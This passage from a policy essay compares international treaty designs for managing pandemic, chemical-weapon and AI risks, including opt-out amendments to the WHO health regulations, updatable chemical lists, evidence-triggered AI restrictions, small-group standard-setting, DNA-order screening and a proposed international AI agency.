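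Short horizons in turn make rivalry harder to manage. A government that expects its rival's next leader to abandon an agreement will want stronger inspections before it signs, or will keep its own programme going as a precaution. If the United States and China paused for the same three months, the gap between them would stay roughly the same. But each would need to verify that the other had stopped, so both would have to let foreign inspectors near the systems they most want to keep secret.

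## Which treaty designs cope better with long-term and fast-changing risks?

Treaty negotiators can decide what happens when a government does nothing, who updates the rules, and when the costs begin, even though they cannot make rivals trust each other or lengthen a president's term. Governments have already tried several designs based on these choices, with mixed results.

### Binding states unless they object

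The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks that may cross borders. When the WHO's assembly adopts an amendment, the Director-General notifies every state. A state then has ten months to reject the amendment or enter a reservation. If it does neither, the amendment binds it twelve months after the notification.

An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, while an opt-out design binds every state that does not object. Suppose 30 of 100 states want a new rule, ten oppose it and 60 do not much care. Perhaps 30 will be bound if each has to ratify, compared with 90 if each has to object. The opt-out design therefore overcomes inattention and crowded parliamentary timetables, which delay many treaties that hardly anyone opposes.

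The assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect less than sixteen months later, on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, count 184 of the 197 parties as bound by them. According to WHO, the Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted a year after the amendments, still lacked its annex in November 2026.

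That comparison makes the opt-out design look better than it is, because negotiators had already removed most of the difficult material. States had submitted more than 300 proposals. Developing countries wanted a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger compliance body but got a committee for mutual learning. South Centre (2025) says the amendments give the WHO no new powers and that the real challenge is putting them into practice. On 31 August 2026, the day the committee was due to hold its first meeting, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, complained that its draft rules would weaken states' oversight of the WHO's staff.

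The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, although its own proposals had started the reform in January 2022. According to a statement published by HHS, the US health department, the amendments "significantly expanded" the WHO's authority and had been written without adequate public input. The first complaint is weak because the Director-General's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

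The second complaint has more force, because a government can commit its country to rules that its parliament never debated just by staying silent. Eleven states initially rejected the amendments. Seven of them did so because their constitutions required parliamentary approval first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Germany, for example, needed a ratifying law. States had made this problem worse in 2022 by cutting the time for objections from eighteen months to ten. Britain, however, reviewed the amendments and accepted all of them within the ten months, according to UK Parliament records.

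The drawback of the design is that different states can be bound by different versions of the regulations. Shideed and Barragán Montes counted three versions then in force. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, it would be unclear what that meant for a state that had never accepted the new alert level.

States using an opt-out amendment procedure still need enough political will to agree on a text, but supporters then do not have to secure ratification in almost 200 capitals. The procedure cannot stop a determined state from leaving, and it would do little for verification of the ban on biological weapons, because states disagree about the text itself.

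### Updating the technical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The lists are in an annex, so members can change them without amending the treaty itself.

A proposed change goes to the treaty's Executive Council. If the council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally binds all members 180 days after they receive notice of the approval. If a member objects, the full conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, so one state can delay a change but not block it.

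The treaty's Scientific Advisory Board advises on developments in chemistry. According to UNIDIR (2026), its 25 members serve as individuals, with rotating terms and an informal balance of regions and genders. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August recommended that such a body's reports openly record dissenting views. Delegates designing the proposed science mechanism for biological weapons have been arguing about the same points.

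In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made its own proposal. After Russia revised it, the members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

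The procedure was fast, but members did not use it until after someone had used the agents in an attack in a city. A former Soviet chemist had publicly described the agents years before, yet in 2013 the Scientific Advisory Board said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Scientists can update a list only if governments tell them what they know, and a government with a secret weapon has strong reasons not to.

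A list can also miss close variants of the substances it names. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the treaty organisation's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed families but was not on the list. The treaty's general ban still covered it, but a list alone would not have. This gap matters even more for viruses and AI models, which are easier to alter than nerve agents.

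Technical updates therefore work best when they add to a broad rule that states have already accepted. An AI treaty could put its testing methods or computing-power thresholds in an annex that members can update, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Each update would require little political will, although agreeing to the original treaty would require a great deal.

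### Agreeing now to act later

Governments that disagree about whether a danger is real may still agree on what to do if it proves real. Suppose a restriction on AI would take 4 units of benefit from each state and, if the danger is real, spare it 20 units of harm. A worried government puts the chance that the danger is real at 50 per cent, and a sceptical one puts it at 5 per cent. If the restriction starts today, the worried government expects to gain 6 units (0.5 × 20 − 4), while the sceptical one expects to lose 3 (0.05 × 20 − 4 = −3).

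A treaty could instead start the restriction only when agreed evidence of danger appears. If the evidence is reliable and arrives in time, each state bears the burden of the restriction only when the danger is real. The worried government then expects to gain 0.5 × 16 = 8 and the sceptic 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so both can sign.

The bargain depends on how accurate the trigger is. If it would go off in more than about 21 per cent of the cases where there is no danger, the sceptic expects to lose and stays out. The worried government would prefer an immediate restriction if the trigger would miss more than a quarter of real dangers.

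The World Bank tried a trigger in 2017, when it sold bonds to pay for the response to epidemics. Investors would lose part of their money if an outbreak met set conditions, which included at least 20 deaths in a second country. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but did not spread enough to meet that condition, so the bonds paid nothing. During covid-19 they paid about $196 million, but only after the virus had reached most of the world. The bank already held the investors' money, so they could not back out. But the conditions that made the bonds predictable for investors also meant that money to help patients came late or not at all.

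For AI, the trigger might be a test result. States could agree in advance that if evaluators found that a model substantially helped untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, no member would allow the model's release until outside experts had approved its safeguards. That way, states would not lose a year arguing about the response once they had the evidence.

Somebody would have to certify that a model had met the condition. Developers know the most about their models but would lose the most from a positive finding. The United States and China would each be hard to convince if the evaluators came from the other country. The UN's scientific panel on AI can describe dangers, but it has no right to inspect a model. A joint team of evaluators from several countries, deciding by a large majority, would be harder to dismiss, but no developer or government has yet promised such a team the access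 it would need.

Governments do sometimes accept independent scrutiny. Hale told Maertens that every government that wants to borrow on the markets has a fairly independent office to assess the future cost of its policies. These governments have a strong incentive because lenders may charge them more if they do not trust the figures. An AI certifier would need similar pressure behind it, perhaps from insurers or large customers who refused to use a model without its approval.

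The WHO's Director-General can already declare a pandemic emergency, and that declaration will also trigger duties under the Pandemic Agreement once the treaty is in force. But when states negotiated the health regulations, they rejected a proposal to let the Director-General issue an "early action alert" for events below the level of an emergency.

That refusal is a bad sign for AI triggers, which would be most useful before a disaster. When states sign, they don't know whose company will be the first to set off the trigger. Once a company does, its government faces an immediate loss, and a leader with a short political horizon would have good reason to dispute the test.

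A trigger therefore mostly postpones the need for political will. Governments could reduce the temptation to break their word by passing the domestic laws in advance, so that the restriction would start automatically unless a legislature voted to stop it. Even an agreement that governments partly ignored might help. Chatham House argues that the quality of the rules that follow a crisis depends heavily on institutional and technical preparation beforehand, and a trigger agreement would at least leave officials with a plan.

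### Starting with the states that hold the technology

A small group can agree more quickly than the whole world. If each state had an independent 98 per cent chance of accepting a text, five states would reach consensus about 90 per cent of the time and 193 states about 2 per cent of the time. When a few countries control most of a technology, they may also be the only ones whose agreement matters at first.

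The Carnegie Endowment cites the Financial Action Task Force as a success. The G7 group of rich democracies created it in 1989 to combat money laundering. It sets standards, assesses countries' laws against them and names the countries that fall short. The arrangement is informal, but banks tend to do less business with blacklisted countries, so governments outside the G7 have changed their laws. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards.

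Carnegie suggests that a similar group could rate countries' AI rules to discourage companies from investing where standards are low. The group could treat any weaker UN standard as a minimum and try to spread its own rules more widely over time.

States outside a group like this have not consented to its rules and may have no reason to follow them. The task force overcame this because almost every country needs access to banks in the G7 countries. An AI group would have similar power over countries that depend on its members' chips, computing services or customers. It would have much less power over China, which has its own developers and a large home market. Carnegie also warns that rival groups such as the BRICS could copy the method and set competing standards, and that poorer countries might see the effort as privileged powers imposing their rules. It recommends including democracies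 such as India in writing the standards.

Allies need less political will to reach an agreement because they already trust one another, but their agreement would leave out the rival whose behaviour worries them most. An agreement that included both the United States and China would cover most of the advanced AI industry, but it would require trust between them, and the lack of that trust has blocked wider agreements. Its main advantage over a wider agreement is that the two governments would not also have to satisfy 191 others.

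A small group works less well for pathogens, because a pact among the countries with large drug industries would leave out many of the governments whose samples and data those countries need.

### Checking orders for DNA

Scientists often order DNA with a specific sequence from companies that make it. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a match looks dangerous, staff ask what the order is for and can refuse it. Screening avoids part of the problem that defeated the biological weapons protocol, because it doesn't require anyone to search a laboratory.

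The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose member companies have promised to screen orders, has long estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of world capacity. That figure is a poor guide to how many dangerous orders screening would stop. A criminal who chose a supplier at random would reach a screening company about four times out of five, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would use one of those.

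No treaty requires screening. British guidance issued in 2024 is voluntary. The United States decided the same year that scientists with federal research money should buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would make screening compulsory. The law needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

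Technical work on screening is further ahead. According to UNIDIR, the international biosecurity organisation IBBIS offers an open-source screening tool and a map of DNA synthesis rules, which together help companies screen orders across more than fifty regulatory frameworks. A free tool matters because screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. The American funding rule addressed the same problem by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen.

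Screening has technical gaps too. A buyer can split a sequence among several companies, or use a benchtop machine to make DNA without placing an order. Software that checks for resemblance to known toxins may also miss one that AI has redesigned. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and several screening organisations showed that this could happen, then improved the software so that it caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins.

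Screening DNA orders takes less political will to start than any of the other designs. Companies began doing it themselves, and a few governments with large biotechnology industries could make it compulsory for most of the market. Covering the rest is harder, because sellers in a single country that tolerated unscreened sales could supply buyers everywhere. Screening also does little against a state weapons programme, which can make its own DNA.

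### An international agency for AI

In spring 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed modelling an agency for the most advanced AI on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Others preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the UN's climate panel as the model. The table draws on Carnegie's comparison.

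| Model | What it gets right | Where it fails for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Countries get help with peaceful uses if they accept safeguards | Countries can turn to rival suppliers, and AI's link to a catastrophic weapon is less direct |
| Aviation agency (ICAO) | Companies that operate across borders need common safety standards | AI has too many uses for one set of standards |
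| Climate panel | It assesses evidence without telling governments what to do | Its main reports take six or seven years |
| International Labour Organization | Employers and workers have seats beside governments | States would have to decide which companies and groups deserve seats |

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and the closest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were computing. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it, which is not possible with uranium.

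The politics of the nuclear bargain were also unusual. Carnegie argues that fear of mutual destruction led the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict the supply of nuclear material. Countries that wanted reactors had no other supplier, so they had to accept strict conditions. Today a country that disliked American conditions on AI might get a model from China instead. An agency could still offer computing power in return for safety rules, but those rules would probably have to be milder than the IAEA's.

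Aviation rules have unusually strong enforcement. If an airline breaks them, all ICAO members are expected to keep it out of their airspace, which would ruin an international carrier. A country could similarly bar an unsafe AI service, but it would struggle to keep out a model that people can download. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, and publishes the results of its safety audits. An AI agency that audited only governments would learn little, because most of the relevant information is inside companies.

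Carnegie's broader objection is that AI resembles electricity more than aviation, since it affects nearly everything. Carnegie would rather teach existing bodies about AI, so that the WHO would handle its use in medicine and ICAO its use in aircraft. This is a sensible way to deal with ordinary applications, but it leaves a gap for the most capable general-purpose models, whose dangers are not confined to one industry.

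A new agency would need more political will than any of the other designs. States would have to negotiate a founding treaty, ratify it, fund the agency every year and let its inspectors in. The convention creating the International Maritime Organization, ICAO's counterpart for shipping, was adopted in 1948 but took effect only in 1958, and the organization still has almost no power to enforce its rules. A new agency is therefore a poor way to bring the United States and China to an agreement, although it could be a good way to carry one out once they had reached it.

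### Is a weak agreement better than a late one?

Some analysts would rather have a weak agreement soon, because a strict treaty written while scientists know little may regulate the wrong thing and then be hard to change. Carnegie argues that non-binding rules can develop along with the technology, and that international bodies can gradually make them firmer. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding but laid the foundation for later treaties.

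Voluntary rules can also include some checking. In the UN Human Rights Council's review process, countries assess one another's records, and parties to the Paris climate agreement set their own targets and report on their progress. Carnegie thinks similar reporting on AI might be possible even between countries with different values.

*Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such pledges change much. In its mathematical model, some leaders share the public's wish for action, while others serve special interests, and voters cannot tell them apart. Each leader announces a plan, and an international organisation publishes it. A leader gives up nothing by announcing a plan, so those who serve special interests can imitate those who want action. Both kinds make ambitious pledges equally often, so voters cannot use the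 pledges to distinguish them. Leaders who want action prove it later through policies that require sacrifice, as they would have done anyway, so the agreement produces no extra effort.

This working paper analyzes an abstract model, with climate policy as its main example. The model assumes that voters see the pledges and draw conclusions from them, but the studies of disaster spending suggest this is optimistic. If voters pay no attention, leaders have less reason to disguise their intentions, but voters also cannot hold them to their promises. Whether or not voters pay attention, a published pledge is unlikely to do much by itself.

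Melnick's result applies to promises of effort. The best argument for quick, weak arrangements is that governments can learn from them. A duty to report AI accidents or share test results can produce useful facts whatever a leader's motives. Governments could still conceal accidents, but a vague ambition for 2035 would not satisfy such a duty. While little is known about the risks, negotiators should therefore ask for information before targets, and set a date for deciding whether to make the rules binding.

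The argument for a weak agreement fails when the agreement itself keeps governments poorly informed. If developers may choose which test results to share, governments could reach the review date knowing little more than when they started. A narrow binding rule on disclosure would then be worth a longer negotiation, even if everything else remained voluntary.
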